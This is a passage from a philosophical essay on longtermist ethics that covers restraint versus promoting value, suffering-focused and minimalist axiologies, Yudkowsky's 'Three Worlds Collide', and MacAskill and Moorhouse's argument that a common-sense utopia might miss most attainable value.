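Liberals already accept part of this. Carlsmith notes that people disagree about which parts of a child's life a parent should control, but that no parent may torture a child, even in private at home. He also thinks that some human-rights abuses inside a country warrant crossing its border.

Both interventions fit the picture of separate spheres, since the victim has a sphere too. A parent who beats a child has already crossed the child's boundary, and the police officer who breaks down the door is defending it. Carlsmith thinks that defending the child's boundary is often what justifies the break-in. It also explains why the officer may stop the beating but may not stay to improve the family's tastes.

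Carlsmith extends the point to digital minds. If people become able to create minds on a personal computer that can suffer, he thinks owning the computer will not entitle anyone to abuse them, and he expects this to cause new tensions. One is that the rule would be hard to enforce. Teachers, doctors and neighbours often notice an abused child, but a mind on a private machine might never meet anyone except its owner, who might run a thousand copies of it overnight. The police could hardly discover such abuse without inspecting what people compute at home, the sort of intrusion liberals most want to prevent. They would also need to know which programs can suffer. Carlsmith doubts that our present concepts of consciousness can bear so much moral weight, and he would rather include too many minds than too few.

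### Suffering that nobody inflicts

A fox that kills a rabbit slowly has not wronged it, because foxes can't understand or respect a claim. No one wrongs a deer that starves in a hard winter either. The argument from boundaries therefore gives no reason to help either animal. If wild animals have rights to their territory, which Carlsmith leaves open, the argument might even count against entering it to help them.

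Anyone who thinks we should help needs the further principle that severe suffering is a reason to act, whatever caused it. Most people already accept something like this for humans. Suppose a hiker carrying strong painkillers finds a stranger in agony from a kidney stone. Nobody caused the pain, and restraint alone would allow her to walk on, but most of us think she ought to help. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) suspects that even people who reject theories of the good will need some substitute for one. Otherwise they could not say that a future with a trillion tortured people is worse than one with a billion somewhat unhappy people.

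A duty to prevent suffering requires much more than a duty to stop abusers, because it continues after the abuse stops, for as long as anything suffers. The philosopher David Pearce hopes that genetically enriched humans will eventually "phase out the biology of suffering throughout the living world". For wild animals, that would presumably mean redesigning a great many species of animals that couldn't consent. Pearce also looks forward to lifelong bliss for humans, but ending suffering would be a vast project even without that goal.

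### Three worlds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, tends to pick cases of suffering when he wants people to see the appeal of intervening. In an interview, he asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens, and to consider taking over their world. Carlsmith observes that Yudkowsky appealed to the aliens' wars, or to their equivalent of factory farming, rather than to their dull uses of resources. Presumably he expected suffering to move people more than waste does. This is some evidence that common sense distinguishes suffering from waste in roughly the way this position does.

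Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) tests the line. In the opening chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a human ship meets a crystalline species whose members may each spawn a hundred children and eat all but one. The children have full-sized brains and can talk, and they scream and protest as the adults catch them. The parents love them, and so regard the killing as a noble sacrifice. Once they had the technology, the aliens could have borne only one child each, but they chose not to. Their word for "good" means "to eat children", and the crew sees little hope of persuading them to stop. Later the crew learns that a child's brain takes about a month to break down inside the parent, and that the child is probably in great pain during that time.

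Some of the crew want to attack at once and rescue the children. This looks like a larger version of the case of the abusive parent, since the children are victims with their own claims. But another officer asks what will happen when the rescued children grow up and want to eat children themselves. Someone suggests altering them so that they bear one child at a time, but the ship's expert on alien minds answers that they would grow up loathing themselves. A police officer can rescue a child without changing the rest of society, whereas the crew would have to imprison, rule or remake an entire species. Carlsmith credits Yudkowsky for having his humans look for ways to save the children while preserving the aliens' culture.

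Then a third ship arrives, carrying the Superhappies, a far more advanced species that has abolished bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict among its own members. They feel other creatures' suffering as their own, and they ask humanity to abolish these things too. Akon, who commands the human ship, says that humans chose to keep them. The Superhappies' envoy replies that human children made no such choice, because a child in pain has no theory about what pain means and only wants it to stop. The humans had said much the same about the children of the other alien species, who run away from their parents.

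The principle behind the crew's rescue might be that outsiders may override a community's way of life to stop severe suffering among those who did not choose it and cannot escape it. The Superhappies could accept this principle unchanged. They would disagree with the humans only about how much pain counts as severe.

The humans might rightly insist that a month of dying inside one's parent is far worse than a broken finger. A high threshold of suffering would permit intervention to prevent the first and forbid it for the second. Such a threshold is probably the best defence for someone who wants a duty to prevent serious suffering and nothing more. But each species would set the threshold by its own experience, and creatures that had never been hurt might sincerely place a broken finger above it.

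The humans could also point out that the alien parents attack their children, while nobody attacks a child who falls out of a tree, so the argument from boundaries justifies force only in the first case. People who have accepted the further principle can't give this reply, because they accepted it in order to help where there was no attacker. The reply also raises some difficulty for other liberals. Many would let a court overrule parents who refused an anaesthetic for their child's operation, and the Superhappies are offering the whole species an anaesthetic that works. Perhaps the humans could accept it for their children and let adults choose for themselves, but the Superhappies want to change the adults as well.

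The Superhappies propose a compromise in which each species gives something up. The child-eaters would eat their young only before the young became conscious, and this change would be forced on them if they refused. Humans would lose pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. The Superhappies would learn to enjoy more complex pleasures, make art that humans like and acquire a sense of humour. To compensate the child-eaters, the Superhappies and humans would also bear extra infants and eat most of them before they became conscious. Akon notices that this is more generous than anything his crew had thought of offering the child-eaters.

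The compromise involves hardly any suffering, so if preventing suffering were all that mattered, it would be close to perfect. Most readers will still recoil from it. One reason might be that the Superhappies would impose it on people who had refused, which restraint forbids. But many people would also be sorry to see humanity adopt it freely, because they care about things that sometimes hurt, such as courage or grief for a friend. Restraint plus a duty to prevent suffering does not explain why losing these things would matter.

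The ship's engineer discovers how to blow up the star where the three species met. This would cut the Superhappies off from humanity, but it would also cut everyone off from the alien children, who would go on dying. In one of Yudkowsky's two endings, humanity accepts the change. In the other, the crew instead destroys the star of a human colony, which closes the route to humanity and leaves the Superhappies free to rescue the children.

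Akon also sees a more self-interested reason for caution. If humans found the first aliens intolerable, the next species they met might find humans intolerable, and it might be stronger. People who expect to meet a stronger species should favour only rules of intervention they could bear to have others apply to them. This gives them a reason to set the threshold for intervention high, but still low enough that someone would have rescued them if they had been the children.

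### Goods as relief

Magnus Vinding uses "suffering-focused ethics" for a family of views that give special priority to reducing suffering. On some of these views, happiness is good but an equal amount of suffering counts for more. On others, no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. A person can hold either view and still think a joyful world is better than an empty one.

Teo Ajantaival has developed a more radical position, which he calls a minimalist axiology. Axiologies usually define the value of a world as its goods minus its bads, but a minimalist one counts only the bads, so no world can be better than one that has none. The bads might be suffering, frustrated desires or violated rights. Joy, love and knowledge still matter a great deal in practice because they help prevent or relieve bads. For example, friendship relieves loneliness, music consoles people, and medical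 knowledge prevents pain. But on this view, a pleasure that did nothing to prevent or relieve anything bad would add no value to the world.

Some common judgements make this sound less strange. Few people grieve for happy Martians who never existed, but we would be appalled to learn that Mars was full of people in torment. Most people also think that a couple who could have a happy child do nothing wrong by remaining childless, but that a couple who knew their child's life would be nothing but agony would have a strong reason not to conceive.

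Another argument resembles Nozick's point about separate lives. Suppose one person is in agony and we create a thousand happy people on another planet. Total happiness goes up, but the person in agony gets nothing from it. A minimalist asks in what sense the happy lives have compensated for anything. Like Nozick's, this argument has a gap. It shows that the happiness doesn't compensate the sufferer, but not that the happiness is worthless.

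### Is an empty future a loss?

The main objection to minimalism is that its defenders can see no loss in an empty future. Imagine a civilization that will last a billion years, full of affection, discovery and music, in which each person has one bad headache. A minimalist who counts headaches among the bads must say that a lifeless universe would be better. By the same reasoning, because paperclips feel nothing, a galaxy full of them is as good as a galaxy can be, and better than one full of flourishing people who sometimes mourn. Minimalists therefore cannot object to the waste that troubled Carlsmith. Nor can they use MacAskill and Moorhouse's test for a near-best future, because 90% of the value of the best feasible future has no useful meaning when the best possible score is zero.

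Ajantaival replies first that such examples isolate lives from one another. We are meant to picture happy people who relieve nobody's pain, and then to be shocked that the theory gives their lives no value. Real people look after others, and if humanity disappeared, nobody would be left to help the remaining animals or any creatures that suffer elsewhere. A minimalist can therefore have strong reasons to want humanity to continue. This is a good answer for the world as it is, but it fails for a civilization that has already cured every serious ill within its reach, because its members would have nothing left to relieve except troubles that their own existence causes.

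Minimalists can also say that an axiology ranks outcomes but is not a complete ethics. Someone may rank an empty world above ours and still accept a constraint against killing. (Some fear that minimalism would recommend killing everyone, but Carlsmith raises the same worry about ordinary utilitarianism.) But a constraint against killing does not address peaceful extinction. If everyone alive freely decided to have no children, and the last of them died content at a great age, nobody would have broken a constraint. Minimalists would have to say that nothing of value in itself was lost, and many would accept this because nobody would be left to miss anything.

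Finally, minimalists can object to the alternative. If goods simply offset bads, then enough mildly pleasant lives would justify creating a world in which some people endured torture from birth to death. Minimalists find this far harder to believe than the claim that an empty planet is no tragedy. It is hard to believe, but one can reject it without becoming a minimalist. Vinding's wider family of views includes one on which ordinary joys have value but cannot outweigh extreme suffering. On that view, creating the world with torture is unacceptable, but the peaceful ending is still a loss.

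People who say only that there is no duty to create positive goods can avoid the objection more easily. They can agree that joy is good, and regret that an empty future would be worse than a joyful one, while holding that nobody owes it to anyone to create that joy. This is a plausible account of right conduct, but it leaves open whether anyone will create enough joy to make the future near-best.

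### How much more should bads count?

Many people are unsure whether goods such as happiness count as much as bads such as suffering, or whether goods count at all. In draft work, MacAskill concludes that people who don't know which moral theory is right should give bads somewhat more weight than goods, but not vastly more. His personal estimate is about 4 to 10 times as much.

An invented example shows how much the weight matters. A lively world has 100 units of good and 8 of bad, and a quiet one has 20 of good and 4 of bad. One unit of good cancels out one unit of bad for someone who weighs the two equally.

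| How bads count | Lively world | Quiet world | Empty world |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as goods | 92 | 16 | 0 |
| 4 times as much | 68 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 times as much | 20 | −20 | 0 |
| Only bads count | −8 | −4 | 0 |

Within MacAskill's range, the lively world always ranks above the empty one, but the quiet world ranks above the empty one at one end of the range and below it at the other. The empty world ranks first and the lively world last only on the minimalist view.

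MacAskill still suspects that work to secure the good the future could contain is generally more important than work on "s-risks", the risks of astronomical amounts of suffering. He expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create bad ones. Suppose that the future will by default fall 50 units short of the good it could contain and will include 2 units of bad. Even if bad counts 10 times as much as good, removing all the bad is worth 20, while supplying all the missing good is worth 50. If the future would instead include 6 units of bad, removing them is worth 60 and becomes the more important task. The conclusion therefore depends on a forecast as well as on the weight given to bad, and someone who accepted MacAskill's weights but expected digital minds to suffer in large numbers could give priority to s-risks.

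His other reason is practical: he thinks s-risks are hard to reduce, and he notes that many people who work on them now describe themselves as "clueless". An agent known to care about suffering might even attract threats to cause it. MacAskill says he is "far from certain" of his ranking and that people should take s-risks seriously. He adds that s-risks might be the top priority for someone with different values or a different view of what can be done. A convinced minimalist would be such a person, because a minimalist sees nothing to gain except further relief.

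## The case for promoting value

MacAskill prioritizes the good that a future might miss over the suffering it might contain, because he expects most futures to miss much of the good they could have had. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an August 2025 essay in the *Better Futures* series, he and Fin Moorhouse defend this expectation by arguing that a future could be peaceful, free and rich, and could please nearly everyone who lived in it, yet have only a small fraction of the value it might have had.

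They compare a near-best future to an uninhabited island that a ship hopes to reach. They think the island is too small for a crew to be likely to run into it without looking for it. If so, people who merely leave one another alone are unlikely to reach a near-best future by luck, and somebody has to aim for it deliberately. They leave to another essay whether enough people would do so, or would get there by trading with those who wouldn't.

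### Common-sense utopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe what they call a common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or elsewhere, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others and to choose among many cultures. Science advances without endangering the world, bargaining has replaced war, and Earth is a natural paradise again. Animals and digital minds suffer very little.

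Many readers would gladly settle for a future of abundance and personal freedom. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this attitude "easygoing liberalism". Easygoing liberals care mainly that people get to live the lives they want, so they think abundance and freedom are more or less enough. They need only think such a future "mostly great", which Moorhouse and MacAskill define as at least half as good as the best feasible future. The best feasible future is one that humanity would reach if things went better than in 9,999 cases out of 10,000.

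The essay first argues that serious moral flaws that most people overlook seem to be normal in human societies. Since the beginning of farming, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment, and often even the victims did not see that these were wrong. Today, the harm we do to farm animals may outweigh most or all of the recent gains in human welfare. People with other values see other present disasters, such as more than 70 million abortions a year or children dying of easily preventable diseases.

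But this history supports restraint as much as promotion. Slavery is a failure of restraint, and a duty to prevent suffering would cover factory farming. By definition, common-sense utopia has already corrected both. The history shows that people overlook grave moral mistakes, but Moorhouse and MacAskill need a different kind of example to show that a society without violence or misery would still be making one.

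### What it might be missing

A common-sense utopia might fall short because it is too small. A galaxy of flourishing people could be billions of times more valuable than a civilization of a hundred billion that never left the solar system. People in the smaller civilization might not notice anything missing, since extra people around distant stars would not make them any better off.

Even a society that wanted the right population would have to decide how to compare populations. Suppose it can support either 1,000 people with a wellbeing of 3 each or 100 people with a wellbeing of 20 each. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the larger population is better, by 3,000 to 2,000. On a critical-level view, the value of a life is its wellbeing minus some positive critical level, so a life below that level subtracts value. If the level is 5, the larger population scores −2,000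 and the smaller one 1,500. The people in either population might be glad to be alive, so the society could not tell from their contentment whether it had chosen the worse one.

Digital beings raise a similar problem, because they may come to vastly outnumber biological ones. If people own them as they now own software, the beings may suffer very little and still have much worse lives than they could have had. Perhaps owning such a being is wrong even if it enjoys its work, or perhaps switching it off is a death. But if digital beings had full voting rights, they could multiply until they controlled society, and anyone who thinks human values are especially important might regard that as a near-total loss.

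People also disagree about what makes a life go well. Hedonists think that only conscious experience matters. Others think that people also need goods such as knowledge and friendship, and still others think that wellbeing is getting what you want. Today they mostly agree in practice, because money, health and education help on all three views. They would stop agreeing once engineers could design minds from scratch. A hedonist might consider a galaxy of blissful machines that know nothing and love no one close to ideal, while someone who cares about friendship might consider it close to worthless. The hedonist might also see a galaxy of striving, accomplished people as a huge waste of material.

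Moorhouse and MacAskill list many more possible mistakes, including banning the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural, and filling the universe with near-identical lives. Another is impatience. Suppose a society gives each year 2% less weight than the year before. It would accept a gain of one unit of value next year in exchange for losing half a unit every year starting two centuries from now, even if the losses lasted a million years and totaled about 500,000 units.

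They argue that often no choice would turn out well on every reasonable moral view, though they don't claim to know the right answer to any of these questions. A society that leaves everyone free to choose will still end up with some population, some treatment of digital minds and some common idea of a good life.

### When one failure spoils the rest

If each mistake removed only a little value, a common-sense utopia could contain several and still be mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may instead be the product of several factors, so that a very low score on one makes the total low. They compare such a future to the life of a person who has good friends, good health and enough money but suffers from severe depression. Her life is one problem away from being excellent, but it may be much closer in value to an average life than to an excellent one.

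Suppose we score three futures from 0 to 1 on each of five factors:

| Future | Scores | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good at everything | 0.9 on all five | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Excellent with one failure | 0.95 on four, 0.05 on one | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| Middling at everything | 0.6 on all five | 0.60 | 0.08 |

The future with one failure has a better average than the middling one but only about half its value.

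Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider random scores, where each factor is independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future has a value of about 0.03, while a future better than 99.9% of the others has a value of about 0.48. A future better than 75% of the others has a value of only 0.034, about 7% as much. On these assumptions, about 1.5% of futures are at least half as good as the one at 0.48.

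Assuming the scores are independent may underestimate how common good futures are. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably also think carefully about wellbeing. If all five scores always moved together, about 13% of futures would reach the halfway mark, compared with 1.5% under independence, but that is still a small minority.

It is also doubtful that every factor multiplies the total. Consciousness probably does, since a universe of elaborate machines that feel nothing might be worthless however varied they were. It is less clear that variety does, since a planet of free, happy and rather similar people seems worse than one where they differ, but hardly worthless. If some factors only add to the total, failing at one loses only that factor's share. To turn their toy model into an argument, Moorhouse and MacAskill would have to defend multiplication for each factor.

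### Fragile values

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) had already argued, more starkly, that a future will contain almost nothing worthwhile unless something that has inherited human values in detail shapes it. A mind with nearly all of our values but no dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another might want the feeling of having made a discovery or found a perfect lover, but not care whether it had done either. A third might make real discoveries with no conscious being there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky wasn't sure that this was possible. Each mind lacks only one thing, but he thought that could be enough to leave the future without value.

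Yudkowsky summed up his positive argument as "No free lunch", meaning that good things come into existence because someone who values them acts to create them. We therefore shouldn't expect a wonderful universe unless someone who wants one has influence over it. This is close to a complete statement of the case for promotion. The generalization goes too far, because evolution produced creatures capable of love without aiming at love. Yudkowsky grants this when he calls evolution's stupidity "morally miraculous", but he can fairly reply that we shouldn't count on something like that happening again.

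*Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different values tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimization. In an ordinary town, a hedonist and a woman who values knowledge above everything vote for the same schools and hospitals, because their values agree on the choices people normally face. But if each could design the inhabitants of a galaxy, he would fill his with blissful, ignorant beings and she would fill hers with joyless scholars.

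Earlier that year, Carlsmith (2024) had found this reasoning incomplete in *An even deeper atheism*, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the agreement breaks down. He also cites Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples involve quite specific kinds of slight difference in values. An agent that has lost its capacity for boredom, for example, isn't obviously typical of agents whose values differ a little from ours.

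The reasoning also applies to humans. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with life in a machine that supplied convincing illusions. By Yudkowsky's standard, their ideal futures would be about as worthless as paperclips. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure might judge each other's galaxies just as harshly. Taken far enough, the argument implies that a person couldn't trust even her own later self, who might have changed her mind after reading a book. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion. He thinks plenty of humans would create futures far better than paperclips, and because the argument leads to trusting nobody, he questions its assumptions.

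Believing that value is fragile can also make peace harder to keep. People who think a rival's future would be nearly worthless have much more to gain by taking control, and the rival can reason the same way. Carlsmith suggests that credible commitments to share power could reduce the danger. Anyone who argues for promoting value because it is fragile must therefore avoid giving everyone a motive to abandon restraint.

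Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the people in common-sense utopia would miss most of the available value because they aren't optimizing very hard for anything. The argument in *No Easy Eutopia* therefore doesn't depend on extreme optimization, whereas Yudkowsky feared a future optimized very hard for nearly the right goal.

### Who should be fussy?

Whether they are right depends on the moral view we judge by. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view fussy if, on that view, a mostly great future is very unlikely (say, less than 1%), assuming that humanity survives and that people try no harder than they do now to bring about the best outcomes. On an easygoing view, many different futures would be mostly great.

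The total view is fussy, meaning that a future can be very good and still achieve only a tiny fraction of the possible value. On this view, value has no upper limit and grows in proportion to resources, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one twenty-billionth of what was possible. A society that settled every galaxy could still fall far short, because some uses of matter are probably far better than others. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that he was exaggerating, but they cite a survey in which more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If the best use of a planet is a thousand times better than an ordinary pleasant use, a universe of ordinary pleasant planets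 has 0.1% of the value it could have had.

Views like this can seem fanatical because they imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most versions of the natural response, which is to put an upper limit on value, lead back to fussiness.

If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, there are probably a great many civilizations beyond our reach that contribute to the total, so anything humanity does adds only a tiny amount. A short enough stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight, so value would still grow almost in proportion to resources over the range humans can affect.

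Suppose instead that the limit applies to the difference humanity makes. A single happy solar system might then take us most of the way to the limit. We also have to decide whether to apply the limit to the good and the bad separately and then subtract, or to subtract first and apply the limit to the balance. For illustration, let one unit of good be the amount in a common-sense utopia around one star, and let n units be worth n/(n + 1), which approaches 1 without reaching it. A unit of bad is equally large in the other direction.

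| Units of good | Units of bad | Limit applied separately | Limit applied to the balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 99 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| 99 | 98 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 99 | 99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If the value of good and the disvalue of bad have separate limits, one unit of bad removes half the value of 99 units of good. It would also remove half the value of the good from 10²² stars, roughly the number humanity could reach. A world with $400 trillion of wealth, about what we have today, could spend only four millionths of a cent on bad things if it kept to that second ratio. Someone who held this view wouldn't need to worry much about the size of the future, but would have to be extremely thorough in eliminating evils.

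Applying the limit to the balance gives an easygoing view, since one bad star among 99 good ones hardly matters. The last two rows show what Moorhouse and MacAskill dislike about it. There are 99 stars of joy and almost as many of misery, and a difference of one star decides whether the whole is mostly great or no better than extinction. They also object to any view on which only the difference humanity makes matters. Such a view can rank an option above an alternative that gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of value, and a better chance of reaching some.

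They conclude that easygoing views are a narrow and rather implausible subset of the possible views. But we can learn little about how likely each view is to be right by counting the kinds of view. Someone may be more confident that common-sense utopia is close to ideal than that any of these objections is decisive. She would have to accept some strange results, as would anyone who accepted the 0.001% gamble.

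Moorhouse and MacAskill also only briefly discuss views on which value rises without limit but ever more slowly, which they consider less plausible and fussier than bounded views. Suppose value rises with the logarithm of the number of stars that people put to good use. Settling many stars would then matter much more than getting most of them. Common-sense utopia around a single star would have almost none of the possible value, but if people used 5% of the reachable stars well and the paperclip-lovers took the rest, the result would have about 94% of the maximum, provided nothing bad happened.

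Most of us are unsure which view is right, and Moorhouse and MacAskill show that the best plan then depends heavily on how we compare value across views. Suppose a cautious plan has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious plan has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a terrible dystopia. If we assume that the gap in value between extinction and the best future is the same on every view, the cautious plan is clearly better. If we instead compare the views in pairs, using goods or bads that seem to have the same value on both, the ambitious plan looks much better.

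Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first method because it gives odd results when we learn more about the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the universe was vastly larger than they had thought. The method implies that this discovery should have made us pay far less attention to views on which size matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the fairest methods make us fussier, though they say they don't want to push strong conclusions. One might distrust any method that gives the most influence to whichever view puts the most at stake.

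### Surviving and flourishing

If most futures fall far short of the best, then preventing extinction preserves less than it seems to. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) calculates the expected value of the future by multiplying two numbers. The first is the chance of surviving this century, where surviving means avoiding extinction and anything else that would leave the future worth close to nothing. The second is flourishing, the average value of the future if we survive, as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future.

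Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and flourishing, the expected value of the future if we survive, is 10% of the best feasible future. These figures are close to what MacAskill believes. The overall expected value is then 8% of the best feasible future. Removing every risk to survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future perfect, without reducing the risks, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. Raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would add as much expected value as removing all the risk.

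| Chance of survival | Flourishing | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from perfecting the future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

An easygoing liberal would use different numbers. If she expects survival to lead to something like common-sense utopia and rates that at 90%, then with an 80% chance of survival she gains 18 points by removing the risk and only 8 by perfecting the future. The arithmetic can't settle her dispute with MacAskill, because each of them must already take a side in it to estimate flourishing.

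MacAskill adds that the worlds we save from disaster may flourish unusually little. In a supplement to the series, he and the economist Philip Trammell imagine that we are equally likely to live in a well-run world or a badly run one. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and 19% flourishing, and the badly run one has a 38% risk and 1% flourishing. Average flourishing is 10%. But if we learn that we have just prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that we live in the badly run world, and expected flourishing falls to 1.9%. Preventing the catastrophe was therefore worth about a fifth of what the 10% average would suggest.

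The comparison of 2 points with 72 measures the size of two problems, but not how hard each is to solve. Since nobody can make the future perfect, what matters in practice is how much progress a given amount of effort would make. On MacAskill's figures, cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth as much as raising flourishing by an eighth of a point. The smaller change may still be harder to achieve, because we know a good deal about how to reduce the risk of a pandemic and very little about how to make the world slightly better in the year one million.

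MacAskill says the strongest argument against his position is that flourishing is harder to make progress on than survival. A single government or company can stockpile protective equipment or fund AI safety research, but work on the rights of digital minds often needs laws, perhaps international ones, and people may resist rules that disadvantage them. He and Trammell guess that the problem of flourishing is about 100 times larger in scale than that of survival and 10 to 100 times more neglected, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable. They treat neglect and difficulty as roughly cancelling out. Even so, MacAskill claims only that the two kinds of work have similar priority.

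*The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) illustrates the worry about difficulty with cavemen, who would have wasted their time trying to improve the distant future because later events would have erased the effects of anything they did. Bentham's Bulldog, who works for Forethought, the publisher of MacAskill's series, replies that we may be in a different position, since people with advanced AI could soon make arrangements that last for billions of years. Present choices would then have lasting effects, but we would still need to work out which choices have good ones. MacAskill and Trammell's best evidence for optimism is that work on AI risk and engineered pathogens also seemed hopeless a decade earlier, until people founded research groups and found useful things to do.

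### Hoping for a gamble

These percentages depend on how Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value. A future is 10% as good as the best if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. So if common-sense utopia is worth 1%, a gamble with a 2% chance of the best future and a 98% chance that everyone dies is better than a guaranteed hundred billion happy lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this seems bizarre.

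They soften it by distinguishing what we should hope for from what we may choose. A person can think a gamble has the more valuable prospects and still think it very wrong to take, because nobody may risk other people's lives in that way. The distinction is real, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose astronomers discover that some natural process has already determined whether humanity will get common-sense utopia for certain or will face the gamble. No one can affect the result or is responsible for it. Most people would surely still hope for the utopia, so their objection can't be only to the act of gambling.

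How much their refusal shows depends on the odds they would refuse. Someone who rejects the gamble at 2% shows only that she values common-sense utopia at more than 2% of the best future, and it could still fall far short. Someone who rejects it at 90% but would accept it at 95% values common-sense utopia at more than 90% of the best future, which makes it near-best by Moorhouse and MacAskill's own measure. Someone who would reject it at any risk of extinction, however small, can't express her view as a number. The same is true of someone who can't rank a future of bliss against a future of achievement, even after one of them is slightly improved. Moorhouse and MacAskill set such views aside and acknowledge that their assumption that every pair of futures can be compared is a substantive one. For people who reject that assumption, the claim that one problem is 36 times larger than another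 may have no meaning.

Part of the argument doesn't depend on numbers. If a society could give its digital workers rich and varied lives without sacrificing anything else, but gives them dull ones, almost everyone can agree that this is a loss and that peace and freedom did not prevent it. But a list of such losses shows only that common-sense utopia could be much better. Moorhouse and MacAskill need to measure value to show that it misses most of the value it could have had.

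These arguments also leave open most questions about right conduct. MacAskill says the series doesn't require consequentialism, and he doesn't claim that people should always maximize the good regardless of the means or the sacrifice. A person could accept every step of *No Easy Eutopia* and still try to improve the future only by means that restraint allows. She wouldn't need a blueprint either. MacAskill thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and he wants society to reach viatopia, a state from which it can find its way to a near-best future.

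### Without impartial goodness

Some people think one future can be better than another only if it is better for someone. MacAskill thinks they will need a substitute for impartial goodness to condemn a future full of torture. He may be right, but a substitute that condemns torture need not also condemn a small population. They could object to torture because its victims have a complaint, and still not object to an uninhabited galaxy, since nobody there could have one.

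MacAskill also says that his argument doesn't require objective moral facts, because people who reject such facts can ask what they would prefer after ideal reflection. This is a good reply to those people in general. It is less persuasive to someone who, after reflecting as carefully as she can, mainly wants people, including her grandchildren, to be safe and free, because common-sense utopia gives her nearly everything she wants.

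Such a person can still accept some of the criticisms of common-sense utopia. Digital beings whose owners give them needlessly poor lives may have a complaint, if they are conscious. So may people whose rulers have banned something that would have greatly enriched their lives. Blissful machines are a harder case, because their makers could have given them friendship only by making very different minds, and it is unclear whether that would have benefited these machines or created others in their place. She has least reason to accept the criticism that the population is too small, since the people who might have lived around other stars don't exist. That criticism also accounts for most of the enormous ratios.

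MacAskill's last reply is that nobody should be certain that impartial goodness is an illusion. A woman who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that it is real has some reason to act as though it mattered. How strong a reason depends on how she compares the stakes on each view, and Moorhouse and MacAskill's two plans show how easily a different method of comparison can reverse a ranking. She might reasonably leave some money to people who hope to fill the galaxies with joy, without believing that she owes it to anyone, much as she insures her house against a fire she doesn't expect.

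## The case for combining restraint with active care for goods

If nobody owes the future any joy, how much joy there is will depend on how many people happen to want it. Carlsmith addresses this problem near the end of *Being nicer than Clippy*, where he says that the more minimal versions of niceness are not enough and that a good future also needs agents who strive for love, joy and beauty. Such agents practise active care, which means protecting and cherishing valuable things as well as making more of them.

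### Is niceness enough?

Carlsmith gives his answer in a single paragraph. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The members of a society could respect property, obey the law and make their laws democratically, and love, joy, beauty and even consciousness could still vanish from it.
2. The universe is indifferent to these goods, so we can't count on it to supply them.
3. There will therefore be substantial amounts of them only if agents who care about them have enough power to keep them in existence.
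4. Minimal liberal norms do not guarantee that such agents will have that power.
5. So minimal liberal norms are not enough for even a minimally good future.

Goods could vanish in this way without any crime. In a footnote, Carlsmith imagines a roughly libertarian world, like the economy of copied human minds in Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which all the sentient agents eventually die, lose their property or lose out to competitors, always by legal means. We can imagine, for instance, that unconscious machines run the most productive firms, and one of these firms buys a family's vineyard at a fair price. The family lives well on the money but leaves a little less to its children. Other families do the same for several centuries. After the last conscious owner dies, the machines keep fulfilling their contracts with one another, but no conscious being is left to enjoy what they produce.

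The claim about the universe needs the same qualification as Yudkowsky's "No free lunch", since unplanned processes such as evolution or competition might produce or preserve some goods. Carlsmith allows for this when he says caring agents are necessary "absent help from an indifferent universe". He also restricts his conclusion to some versions of liberal norms. Thicker norms would do more to help caring agents survive, but only as long as someone remains who can ask for help.

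How much power is "enough" again depends on the standard. In the paperclip world, the small share held by people who love joy and beauty is enough to avoid an empty future. To reach a near-best future, they might need a much larger share, or might have to persuade or pay the other owners to use their shares differently.

### From some agents to each agent

Carlsmith's argument is about what the world must contain, and it doesn't yet show that anyone has a duty. A village on a dangerous coast needs someone to keep the lighthouse lamp burning, but most of the villagers can sleep at night. The need means that ships will be wrecked if nobody keeps the lamp, not that even one villager has a duty to keep it. That duty would require a further moral principle, perhaps that people who benefit from the lamp owe a fair share of its upkeep, or that anyone who can easily prevent a great loss should do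 so. Carlsmith supplies no such principle here, and his conclusion doesn't require one.

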